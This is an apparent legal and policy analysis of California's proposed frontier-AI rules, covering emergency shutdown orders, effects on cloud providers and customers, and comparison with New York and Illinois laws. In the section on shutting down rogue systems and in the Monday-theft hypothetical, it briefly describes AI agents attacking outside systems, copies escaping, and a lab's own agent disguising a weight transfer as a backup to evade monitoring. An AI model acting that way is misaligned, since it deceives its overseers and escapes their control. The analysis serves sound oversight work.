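AI labs tend to oppose giving the government the power to shut down their models, according to Moses. They have a serious constitutional argument, because the Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. A mistaken order could cost a company tens of millions of dollars a day, interrupt its customers' work and permanently drive some of them to competitors. Some of that damage would remain even if a judge canceled the order a week later.

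Supporters answer that some harms happen too quickly to wait for a hearing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), observed that SB 53 "lacks emergency response" and warned that slow work on standards, verification and transparency might not protect people from unexpected dangers. The usual alternative is a lawsuit, and California sued over the July attack four months after it happened. Concern about speed has grown since then. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that by some estimates AI could be training more powerful successors on its own as soon as next summer.

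American courts have long accepted this argument in public health cases. In 1908, in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*, the Supreme Court let a city seize and destroy food without first holding a hearing if its inspectors considered the food rotten. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound.

A federal mining law is a closer match because mining companies, like AI labs under an emergency shutdown order, could lose the use of a valuable operation before being heard. The law required inspectors to order an immediate halt to surface mining that put the public in imminent danger. The company could then ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* in 1981.

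But the Court also relied on the law's criteria, which it found specific enough to control what officials did and reduce the risk of mistakes. The act treated a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix it. California could write a similar test for AI by asking whether the harm would probably occur before a court could hold a hearing. A bill that referred only to "an emergency" would be much easier to challenge in court.

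Product safety law has a precedent for giving the company the first chance to act. Under a 2011 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing food that is likely to cause serious illness or death, but it must first invite the company to stop voluntarily. If the company refuses, the order takes effect immediately, and the FDA must offer a hearing within two days. Only the head of the agency can order a full recall.

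The FDA did not issue its first mandatory recall order under that law until 2018, when a company refused to recall supplements contaminated with salmonella. Firms usually cooperate when they know the government can compel them, and a shutdown power for AI might work the same way.

These comparisons are weak in one respect: experts usually agree on the result of a laboratory test for salmonella in food, but they may disagree completely about what an AI model would do next. The risk of a mistaken order is therefore higher for AI. That risk is one of the main things courts consider when they decide how much process a company is due, and they also weigh the company's losses and the government's reasons for hurrying.

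A higher risk of mistakes is a good reason to hold the later hearing very quickly, and may even be a reason to involve a judge at the start. Judges can already approve search warrants by telephone at night, and a duty judge with technical advice could perhaps review a shutdown request within two or three hours. AI agents can do a lot of damage in that time, so the state would still need to act without waiting for a judge in the worst cases. But a bill could make the official's order expire after 24 hours unless a judge confirmed it. That would protect companies much better than a hearing weeks later, with almost no loss of public safety.

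### Free speech

An order that withdraws a chatbot from the public stops it from giving millions of people information, advice and opinions. A company could argue that this is a prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech before it happens. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. They have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are. Even if the answers aren't protected, users may have their own right to receive information.

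The state's best reply is that it would be stopping dangerous conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to seek the closure of a bookstore that officials said was being used for prostitution. The closure would also have stopped book sales, but the books were not the reason for it. This reasoning fits an order to halt agents that are breaking into a utility's computers well. It also fits an order to stop a training run, since training publishes nothing.

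The reply is weaker when the danger is the information itself. If the state withdrew a model for giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, it would be acting because of what the model tells people. SB 53's exception for information available elsewhere helps the state's case, and a court would probably give great weight to preventing mass deaths. But the state would still struggle to justify removing the whole chatbot if the company could block only the dangerous answers.

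Officials could also abuse shutdown orders. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could claim that the model was manipulating the public and call that a loss of control. A bill could forbid orders based on the viewpoints a model expresses and require the state to prove its case at the hearing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court imposed similar safeguards on film censors. They had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief.

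## What would reach cloud providers, customers and other business partners

A frontier developer may rely on chips, a building and power lines owned by three different companies, and thousands more may sell products that stop working without its model. The GovOps proposals could affect these partners in three ways. A statute could give a partner duties that the state could enforce. A developer could add duties to its contracts because it needs a partner's help to obey the law. Or a partner could lose service when the developer or the state restricts a model.

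Most partners are unlikely to face new statutory duties, because GovOps would mostly keep SB 53's focus on frontier developers. The Governor of California's release calls for companies to be able to shut down "their models", and a company that rents out chips or buys access to a chatbot has no frontier model of its own. A bill that used the release's broader wording about "all AI companies" could still reach these partners.

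Contracts would probably have a wider effect, including outside the state. According to California's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. A California statute may not apply to a data center in Ohio, but the data center would still be bound by its contract with a developer in San Francisco.

| Proposal | Statutory duty on partners | Duty passed on by contract | Loss of service |
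|---|---|---|---|
| State safety standards | Unlikely | Likely for companies that store or run a model | Possible if a model fails and the developer withdraws it |
| Independent verification | Certain for auditors under existing law, unlikely for others | Likely: access to records and systems | Possible delays to new models |
| Faster incident reports | Unlikely | Very likely: prompt warnings and logs | None |
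| Reports and caps on automated research | Unlikely | Likely: computing records from cloud providers | Unlikely for customers |
| Containment protocols | Unlikely | Very likely for cloud providers | Brief, during drills |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Undecided for infrastructure companies | Very likely | Certain for anyone using a model that an order takes offline |

### Cloud and data-center operators

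California legislators have tried to regulate cloud operators before. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have applied to anyone running a large enough computing cluster. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, operators would have had to investigate prospective customers, keep records of those checks for seven years and give them to the state on request. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customers were using to train or run models. The Attorney General could have sued operators as well as developers.

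SB 53 has no such duties, and the Governor's list of proposals does not bring them back. Legislators could still revive them, because the text already exists and a cloud operator could be very useful in stopping a model if its developer refused to. A bill that stayed close to the recommendations would leave these duties out.

The operator would have difficulty knowing which chips to turn off. Suppose a lab rents 20,000 chips and uses 15,000 to serve customers and 5,000 to run experimental agents. The operator can see which machines are busy and how much data they send, but the lab controls the software. The operator could stop all 20,000 chips quickly, but it could not tell which 5,000 were running the agents unless the lab had labeled them.

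A containment protocol would probably solve this through a contract between the lab and the operator. The lab would agree to label each job with the model it runs, and the operator would agree to stop all jobs with a given label on request, at any hour, and to take part in drills. An IVO could then test the whole arrangement instead of only the lab's part.

Some cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models through their own services. If a new bill covered only models under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, it would need to specify whether that includes copies a cloud company runs for its own customers. Otherwise a developer could shut down every copy it ran itself while the same model remained available through a reseller.

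An operator might lose little money in a shutdown, because customers often pay for reserved chips whether they use them or not. At $2 per chip per hour, the lab with 20,000 chips would owe $960,000 a day for chips it could not use. The lab would have good reason to ask for a discount during a state-ordered shutdown, but the operator would have as much reason to refuse if the lab's conduct had led to the order.

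### Internet and electricity companies

GovOps reportedly names internet and electricity companies in connection with a shutdown. It is undecided whether a bill would require them to act or only let the state ask for help.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system quickly. Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, on-site backup power could keep the machines going, as it did at data centers in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The law is also unclear about which institution could give the order and who would have to obey it.

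The paper found that a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback. Colgan and colleagues also criticized existing policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. They published three weeks before GovOps did. GovOps's tested containment protocols partly address that criticism, but only for a developer that cooperates.

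Before cutting power to a building that houses an AI lab, a power company would want a written order from the state that identified the site. It would also want legal protection against claims from other tenants, such as a bank whose computers could shut down too. The data-center operator would also have to turn off the generators and batteries, and an operator willing to do that could probably just turn off the relevant machines instead.

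Cutting the internet connection looks like a better last resort. It could stop agents from attacking outside systems even while the generators ran, and it would be less likely to destroy evidence on the machines. But a large data center usually has connections from several carriers, so an order would have to reach all of them. Cutting the connections would also do nothing about copies that had already moved elsewhere.

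### Businesses that build on a frontier model

A company that buys access to a model and puts it in a product would probably have no new statutory duties. But in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to make four groups responsible for the security of whatever systems each one controls: developers, companies that host and run models, "deployers" (businesses that put a model or a product built on one in front of customers), and the customers themselves. Under that plan, a company selling AI-based software to hospitals would have duties as a deployer, and the hospitals might have duties as users.

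OpenAI has a reasonable case, because a developer cannot fix a weak password on a customer's server. But OpenAI's plan would reach far more businesses than GovOps's, most of them unfamiliar with AI safety laws, and would move some responsibility away from companies like OpenAI. Legislators could limit the burden by applying such duties only to deployers that let agents act on outside systems.

Under GovOps's proposals, most of a customer's new obligations would come from faster incident reporting. When an incident occurs in a customer's product, the customer may notice it first and may have the only complete logs. Because the developer would have only 48 hours to report, it would probably ask customers to report certain events within perhaps 12 hours, name someone who can answer questions at night, and keep the relevant logs.

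A rule that required developers to preserve transcripts after an incident, or to give verifiers full access, could conflict with promises developers have already made. Some business customers pay for a service that deletes their data quickly or never stores it. A bill could exempt customers' data, but misuse and loss of control could then go unnoticed in the exempt traffic. A better compromise might be to let developers store encrypted data briefly and open it only after a credible warning.

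Customers would also want to know which of the containment protocol's four levels applied to their product. Halting only a model's agents might stop work at a company that uses them to process invoices, without affecting a translation service that runs on the same model.

### Evaluators and contractors

Evaluators are the only partners sure to have their own duties, because AB 1405 already regulates them. The law probably doesn't currently cover a specialist whom a lab hires to test whether a model can write malware, if no California law requires the test. If the state added that test to its baseline standards, the work could become a covered audit, and from 2029 the specialist would have to register before doing it.

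A contractor who only labels training data or repairs servers would not become an auditor. Such workers might still see serious problems, but SB 53 gives them little protection. Its whistleblower rules apply to "covered employees", which Baker McKenzie defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A July 2025 version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analyzed, also covered contractors.

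GovOps's recommendation to protect contractors would change supply contracts. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting specified dangers. If contractors had the same protection, a developer would have to add an exception for such reports to the confidentiality agreements that its evaluators and suppliers sign. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest, and contractors would presumably want that too.

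A drafter could easily overlook the contractor's direct employer. Suppose an evaluator from a staffing agency tells the Attorney General that a lab has hidden a failed safety test. The lab is forbidden to retaliate, but it complains to the agency, which fires the evaluator. SB 53's retaliation rule wouldn't cover the agency because it applies only to frontier developers. California's general whistleblower law might help if the evaluator had reported a suspected violation of law, but it would be simpler for a bill to forbid suppliers such as the agency to retaliate as well.

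### Investors and affiliates

An affiliate's revenue can make a frontier developer "large", but the affiliate does not take on any of the developer's duties. Suppose an investment fund owns a hotel chain with $2 billion in revenue and then buys 60 percent of a small frontier lab. The chain's revenue would make the lab large, so the lab would have to publish a safety framework, but the chain would not.

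GovOps reportedly would not change this, so the effect on affiliates is fairly certain. They would have to share revenue figures with the lab, and an investor would want to know before buying control whether the purchase would subject the lab to heavier duties. SB 53 does not set a percentage of shares that counts as control, so it is unclear whether an investor with 40 percent of the shares, half the board seats and a veto over the budget would have it.

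If legislators adopted a research-spending test that included affiliates, a fund would also need to track its other companies' AI budgets. An investor that was not a developer would have no containment duties under the proposals. But it could lose money if a shutdown order cut the lab's sales, so it would probably ask to see the results of containment drills before investing.

### A hospital software company loses its model

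A hypothetical company sells 40 hospitals software that reads patients' messages and moves the urgent ones to the top of the nurses' list. The software depends on one frontier model. Each hospital pays $25,000 a month, $1 million in total, and the company pays the model's developer $150,000 a month. Agents running on that model then break into other companies' systems, and the developer refuses to stop them. The state orders the whole model offline, and it stays offline for six days.

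The service fails first. If a hospital receives 600 messages a day and a nurse takes two minutes to read each, reading them all takes 20 hours. Three nurses sharing the work would need almost seven hours, and a message about chest pain could be near the bottom of the pile. The software should tell the nurses immediately that sorting has stopped, because the greatest danger is that they trust a list no longer in order of urgency.

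The company could switch to another developer's model, but probably not within a few hours. Federal health privacy law generally requires it to have a suitable contract with the second developer before sending patients' data. The company also needs to know how well the second model works, for example by running 10,000 old messages through it and counting the urgent ones it misses. If the Food and Drug Administration regulates the software as a medical device, the agency might have to review the change. A company that had done all this in advance could be running again within minutes.

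**The software company's contract with the developer** might not help it much. California's Civil Code excuses a party when "the operation of law" prevents it from performing, even if the contract says otherwise. The developer would argue that it could not both obey the order and provide the service. The software company would have a strong answer, because courts generally do not excuse a party whose own fault caused the obstacle. The state could issue an order only if the developer was unable or unwilling to contain the threat, so the order would be some evidence of fault.

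Winning that argument may still not cover the company's losses. Contracts for online services often limit customers to a partial refund for lost time, and six days out of 30 would entitle the company to $30,000. If its own contracts promised the same refund, it would owe the hospitals $200,000. If it had also agreed to cover their extra staffing costs, two additional nurses at each hospital, working eight hours a day at $80 an hour, would add $307,200 over the six days. The company would then owe about $507,000 and recover $30,000.

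**The hospitals' claims** would be harder to defend against than the company's own claim against the developer. The state ordered the developer to stop the model but did not order the company to stop sorting messages. The hospitals could argue that the company should have had another model ready. Many contracts excuse a supplier's failure if it was caused by government action beyond the supplier's reasonable control, but that excuse would be weaker once a statute had made shutdowns a known risk.

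A patient harmed by the delay could sue the hospital, the software company or both, and the limits in the contracts between them would not bind the patient. SB 53 created no new liability, so the patient would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. The hospital's best defense would be that it had a safe manual procedure and followed it. If the model had been sorting messages badly before the shutdown, a California law in force since January 2026 would bar the software company from defending itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

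Unless a bill created a right to compensation, a customer of a shut-down AI model would probably recover nothing from the state. The closest precedent is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), in which a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the federal government took over the steel company's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and owed the customer nothing.

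Legislators could do more for the hospitals by making a total shutdown less likely. The software only sorts text, so it could have safely kept running if the order had covered only agents. A containment protocol could list customers whose loss of service would endanger people and require the developer to warn them first. A bill could also let these customers ask for a supervised exception, though the state should refuse if it could not tell whether the sorting service was safe.

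### The contract terms

Lawyers for the software company would want to settle six matters with the developer before any shutdown, and then check that its contracts with the hospitals match:

- **Notice.** The developer should warn the company as soon as it expects a restriction, through a contact who answers at night. An emergency order may allow no warning, so the contract should also require a message within minutes of the model going offline.
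- **Suspension.** The contract should say who can suspend the service, for what reasons and for how long. The company will want the developer to suspend only the affected features, and to let it leave without a penalty if the suspension lasts more than, say, ten days.
- **A fallback model.** An older model from the same developer is easy to switch to, but the order may cover it as well. A second developer's model on a different cloud service is safer and costs more to keep ready. The contract with the first developer should not forbid the company to use or test it.
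- **Audit cooperation.** Verifiers may need logs that include patients' messages. The contract should say who removes names and medical details, where the verifier may read the logs and how long anyone may keep them.
- **Incident information.** The company will have to warn the developer quickly about strange behavior, and should get warnings in return. A developer's report to Cal OES is confidential, so the company cannot count on learning about a danger from the state.
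- **Allocation of loss.** The usual refund should not be the only remedy when the developer's own conduct led to the order. The company could ask for a higher limit in that case, perhaps a full year's fees, or $1.8 million. It should also check its insurance, since many policies exclude losses from government orders.

A company that pays $150,000 a month may not have the bargaining power to get all of this, because large developers often offer smaller customers standard terms and decline to negotiate. For such a company, the fallback model is the most valuable item on the list. The company can arrange one without the first developer's agreement, and unlike a refund, a fallback model can help a nurse find the message about chest pain.

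## How the proposals compare with New York's and Illinois's laws

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and both laws now closely resemble California's SB 53. Adopting the GovOps recommendations would move California away from a model that the other two states chose largely to match. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, counted Illinois as the third state with such a law in July. A late October comparison by the think tank AEI still covered only those three states.

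### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version was stricter than California's law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also based coverage on spending instead of revenue, applying to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

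Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they passed the changes early in 2026. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and release risk summaries with new models, much as in California. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and changed the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

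New York passed a spending test and then dropped it, and GovOps now wants California to add one. New York's reversal is weak evidence against the idea, because Hochul's stated aim was to share a benchmark with California. If California adopted a spending test, New York would have less reason to do without one.

New York's amended act still differs from SB 53 in two important ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement with this office identifying their owners and must help pay its costs.

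The department is a sensible place for the AI office because it has handled urgent reports since 2017, when it began requiring banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The office can also write regulations, so New York could fill in some details of its law without passing a new one.

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that the state Senate had passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0. Most of the act's duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

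Most of the Illinois act would be familiar to a company that already complies with California's SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists what a developer must publish with a new model, and these requirements closely follow California's. Both states let a developer put this information in a system card, the technical document that labs usually publish at release.

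The main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has met the act's requirements for safety frameworks. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before this duty begins, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If Illinois measures size by the previous calendar year's revenue, as California does, a frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin that April.

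The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer may set security and confidentiality rules, such as letting the auditor read sensitive files only on the developer's computers. The auditor must report on whether the developer "substantially complied".

"Substantial compliance" leaves room for judgment. Suppose a company's framework promises 20 tests before every release and the company ran 19. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance if the missing test covered a minor risk, but that finding would be hard to defend if the missing test was the only one that checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

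A more serious limitation is that Illinois's auditor checks a company against the company's own framework. The audit should reveal broken commitments, but the developer with the lax pathogen threshold in the earlier example could pass every year. GovOps would address both problems by having verifiers test the models and by setting a state minimum.

### The four sets of rules

The table compares the three laws with the GovOps proposals. "Undecided" marks points that GovOps has left open.

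| | SB 53 today | California's proposals | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Adds tests for research spending and dangerous capabilities. **Undecided:** the spending figure and how to test capabilities | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
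| Who sets safety thresholds | The developer | The state sets a minimum. **Undecided:** what it contains | The developer | The developer |
| Mandatory outside audits | None | During training, development and deployment. **Undecided:** who chooses and pays the verifier | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours | 72 hours | Reportedly 72 hours |
| Auditor's right to unredacted material | None | Full access, and the state also gets unredacted reports. **Undecided:** exactly what full access covers | None | Yes, where reasonably necessary for the audit |
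| State power to order a shutdown | None | Yes, in an emergency. **Undecided:** who decides and how long an order lasts | None | None |
| State power to cap automated research | None | Yes, for later use. **Undecided:** the trigger and the limit | None | None |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | **Undecided** | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
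| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | **Undecided** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | **Undecided** | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The Illinois deadline comes from Tech Jack Solutions, which reported it before Pritzker signed the bill and advised companies to check the text. The penalties and start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

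Most of the large differences in the table are between California's proposals and the three enacted laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the enacted laws very similar in scope and substance, with Illinois's audits as the main exception.

### What would change inside a company

A lab preparing for an Illinois audit mostly needs good records. For example, if it promised in its framework that two managers would approve every release, it should keep the signed approvals. A few employees might spend several weeks on the audit each year.

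GovOps's verifiers might work inside the lab all year, which would cost the lab far more than an annual audit but let the verifiers find problems sooner. An Illinois auditor who visited every January could learn about a skipped test eleven months late, when customers might already be using a newer model.

The two systems also differ in who can see a developer's confidential information. A developer that redacts documents under SB 53 must keep the originals for five years, but the act does not give anyone a specific right to inspect them. An Illinois auditor may read unredacted documents under the developer's confidentiality rules. Under GovOps's proposals, unredacted verification reports would also go to the state, and the developer would have less control over what officials did with them.

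A company that reports an incident to California should not assume that officials in New York or Illinois will see the report. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text in AGORA, but it does not mention other states' agencies. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

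Neither New York nor Illinois has an equivalent to California's proposed power to stop a model, but its use would still affect their residents, because a developer usually serves customers across the country with the same model. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model everywhere, an accounting firm in Chicago would lose it too.

A cap on automated research would spread to other states in the same way, because a lab cannot develop a model more slowly for Californians alone. Under the bill that Becker and Bonta introduced in December, Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News. One state's emergency agency would therefore help set the pace of AI research nationwide. Other states could reasonably object that they had no say, though they would also get whatever safety benefit the cap provided without hiring anyone to run it.

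### Penalties and who can impose them

Each state's Attorney General enforces its law. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. New York and Illinois set a higher maximum for repeat violations than for first ones.

SB 53's civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but is not liable for that penalty. Treating a ten-person company with a dangerous model as a frontier developer under GovOps's capability test might therefore achieve little unless legislators also extended the penalty clause to companies of its size.

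Penalties can add up across states. Suppose a large developer publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk on its website, and California, New York and Illinois all successfully sue. If each court counts one violation, the developer could owe up to $3 million. If it did the same thing again, it could owe up to another $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois). A company with $18 billion in annual revenue takes in $7 million in less than three and a half hours.

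The total fine could be higher if a court counted several violations in one episode. Even so, a large lab would probably worry more about bad publicity than the fine. New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been harder to ignore, though still less than one day's revenue for this company.

Covered employees can enforce part of SB 53 themselves by suing an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger. A court may order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This demanding standard may encourage some employees to report dangers.

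### An attempted theft on a Monday morning

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, a security engineer at a large developer finds that someone used an employee's stolen password over the weekend to enter a server that stores model weights. The intruder started copying the weights, but an automatic limit on large transfers stopped the copying. Nobody has been hurt. Suppose also that California has adopted GovOps's recommendations as described and that every deadline runs from the engineer's discovery.

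- **SB 53 today:** The developer owes Cal OES no report, because the intrusion did not cause death or injury. It must still follow the security and incident-response procedures in its own framework.
- **California's proposals:** The developer must report the attempt to the state, presumably through Cal OES, by 9 a.m. on Wednesday 8 March. If the attempt created an imminent catastrophic risk, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
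- **New York:** The developer probably owes the Department of Financial Services no report, since the amended act closely follows California's definitions.
- **Illinois:** The developer probably owes the state no report either. Its auditor could later ask whether it had followed the security practices in its framework.

New York's original bill might have produced a different result. It counted unauthorized access to model weights as a safety incident if the access gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. A company could have argued that a blocked transfer did not increase the risk much, but it would have had to consider the risk.

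Suppose the transfer limit failed and the intruder stole a complete copy. Four weeks later, on Monday 3 April, the developer learns that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. SB 53 would now require a report to Cal OES by 18 April. If New York and Illinois use the same definition and count from the same moment, the reports they require would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 6 April. If more patients were in imminent danger, SB 53 would also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

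Under the proposals, California would have learned of the theft on 8 March, four weeks before the deadline in the other two states. Officials could have used that time to warn hospitals and other likely targets. The extra four weeks are a much better argument for GovOps's change than the difference between 48 and 72 hours.

The result could also change if the intruder was one of the lab's own AI agents. Suppose an agent disguised the transfer as a routine backup to get past the lab's monitoring. If that deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require a report to Cal OES by 21 March, even though nobody was hurt. The deadline would be 8 March under the proposals and probably 9 March in New York and Illinois.

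Other laws could apply regardless of who the intruder was. If the company is publicly traded, federal rules generally give it four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it decides the incident is material to investors. The company would also be wise to call the FBI on Monday morning, because reporting to a state office is not enough to get the intruder caught.

### One compliance program for three states

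A large developer could probably satisfy all three states with one program that follows the strictest rule on each point. The developer would write one framework, publish one system card for each model, and prepare every incident report within 48 hours. If California required certified verifiers, they could also produce the annual report that Illinois requires, as long as they met both states' independence rules.

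The developer would still have to file New York's ownership statement, pay its share of the office's costs, and send incident reports to each state separately. It should generally send the same text to every state at the same time. If it told California that an attack had failed and told New York the next day that the attack had partly succeeded, it would have to explain the difference to both states' Attorneys General, even if it had a good reason for it.

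An audit that checked only Illinois's requirements would probably not fall under California's AB 1405. But if the audit also assessed the developer's compliance with SB 53, the auditor would have to register in California from 2029. A developer that wants one audit for both purposes would therefore have reason to choose a firm that plans to register.

City rules should add little to developers' compliance work, because SB 53 overrides newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. A future federal standard could also reduce duplication. Under all three laws, meeting such a standard can count for incident reports, and under Illinois's it can also count for frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

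Law firms disagree on how to describe the combined effect of the three states' laws. Levi and colleagues wrote of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argued that the three states had effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and across the country. For frontier developers, the second description is more accurate today, because the three laws require mostly the same documents and a framework published for California is public everywhere.

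GovOps's proposals would make the three states' laws less alike, but developers might still be able to use one compliance program for all of them. A company that met a stricter California standard would usually meet the weaker ones too. Using one program would be difficult if two states' requirements conflicted, for example if New York's office required a test that California's standards prohibited as too dangerous. No such conflict exists yet, but it becomes more likely as more agencies write technical rules.

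### Which rules would spread

A strict state rule is most likely to become national practice when a company cannot follow it in one state only. Carmakers once built some cars to California's emissions limits and others for the rest of the country. An AI lab can hardly secure a model for California alone, because an intruder who steals the weights in Oregon gets the same model Californians use. Training and most safety testing also happen once, before the model reaches any customers.

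For this reason, Illinois's audit will probably become the national practice from 2028 unless California requires something stricter first. A lab has one framework and one set of records, so the audit will in effect cover its work for customers in all 50 states. GovOps's minimum standards and checks during training would also in effect apply nationwide.

A developer that must report an incident such as a theft to California within 48 hours has no duty under California's law to tell officials in another state, like Texas. Texans might benefit indirectly if the report led the developer to fix a flaw, but their officials might not learn of the incident.

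A lab could try to avoid a strict state law by blocking users in that state. This would be fairly easy in Illinois, and a company might threaten to do it if the audits became very expensive. Blocking users in California, New York and Illinois would be much harder, since lawmakers there estimate that the three states together account for about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). A lab based in San Francisco would also gain little by blocking Californian customers, because California could still regulate the company training the models.

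### Whether disclosure is enough

AEI, which generally favors free markets, supports part of what the three states have done. John Bailey, writing for AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He also credits transparency laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

Ziosi and colleagues support California's approach but put more weight on government checks of what companies disclose. They also expect incidents like this year's break-ins to become more frequent and more serious.

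Bailey's argument is a good reason to let an agency update any state standards instead of writing them into a statute, though the agency would still have to keep up with the labs.

The same argument is much weaker against audits. Illinois's audits do not require the state to predict how AI will develop, because the auditor only checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Someone who wants the law to hold developers to their commitments has good reason to support that check, because without it a company can break a promise and the public may never find out.

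Moses, who is more critical of disclosure, argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. He wants labs to accept more independent evaluators. His short overview gives little evidence that the reports are consistently flawed, but if he is even partly right, letting outsiders check existing reports would help more than requiring companies to write more of them.

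The harder disagreement is over whether the state should set minimum standards. Illinois's audits could help settle it. If auditors find that labs follow their frameworks but serious incidents keep happening, the frameworks are probably too weak, and a state minimum is the natural next step. If auditors find that labs often break their own rules, California might do better to start with larger penalties and closer checks. But the audit requirement does not begin until 2028, and a lab could train several new generations of models before the first results arrive.

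## How the proposals could become law, and what could block them

California's legislators are unlikely to wait for Illinois's audits. They introduced the first AI safety bills of the new session on its opening day, 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on a law in January. Legislators could still weaken the proposals, voters could suspend them, Congress could override them, or a court could find that they reach too far beyond California.

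### From a bill to a duty

A bill needs a majority in each house (41 of 80 Assembly members and 21 of 40 senators) and the governor's signature. Legislators generally may not act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so the December bills can have their first hearings in early January. In the first year of a session, members usually have until late February to introduce bills, until early June to pass them in their first house, and until mid-September to finish. The governor then has about a month to decide on the last bills. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators haven't done so in more than 40 years.

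Newsom leaves office on 4 January, so Becerra will decide. He said he would work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority", according to the Governor of California's collection of reactions. He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI), though he left room to "calibrate further" as evidence comes in.

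The expert group published its report in June 2025, and SB 53 took effect less than seven months later. On 9 July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to the bill based on the report, as described in his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law "largely adopts" the group's recommendations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). But legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

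Wiener already had a bill moving through the legislature when the experts finished. GovOps published its report between sessions, so its supporters have to start with a new bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 13 months after the report's release. Moses lists several ways to avoid that wait, including an urgency clause, a budget bill and a special session.

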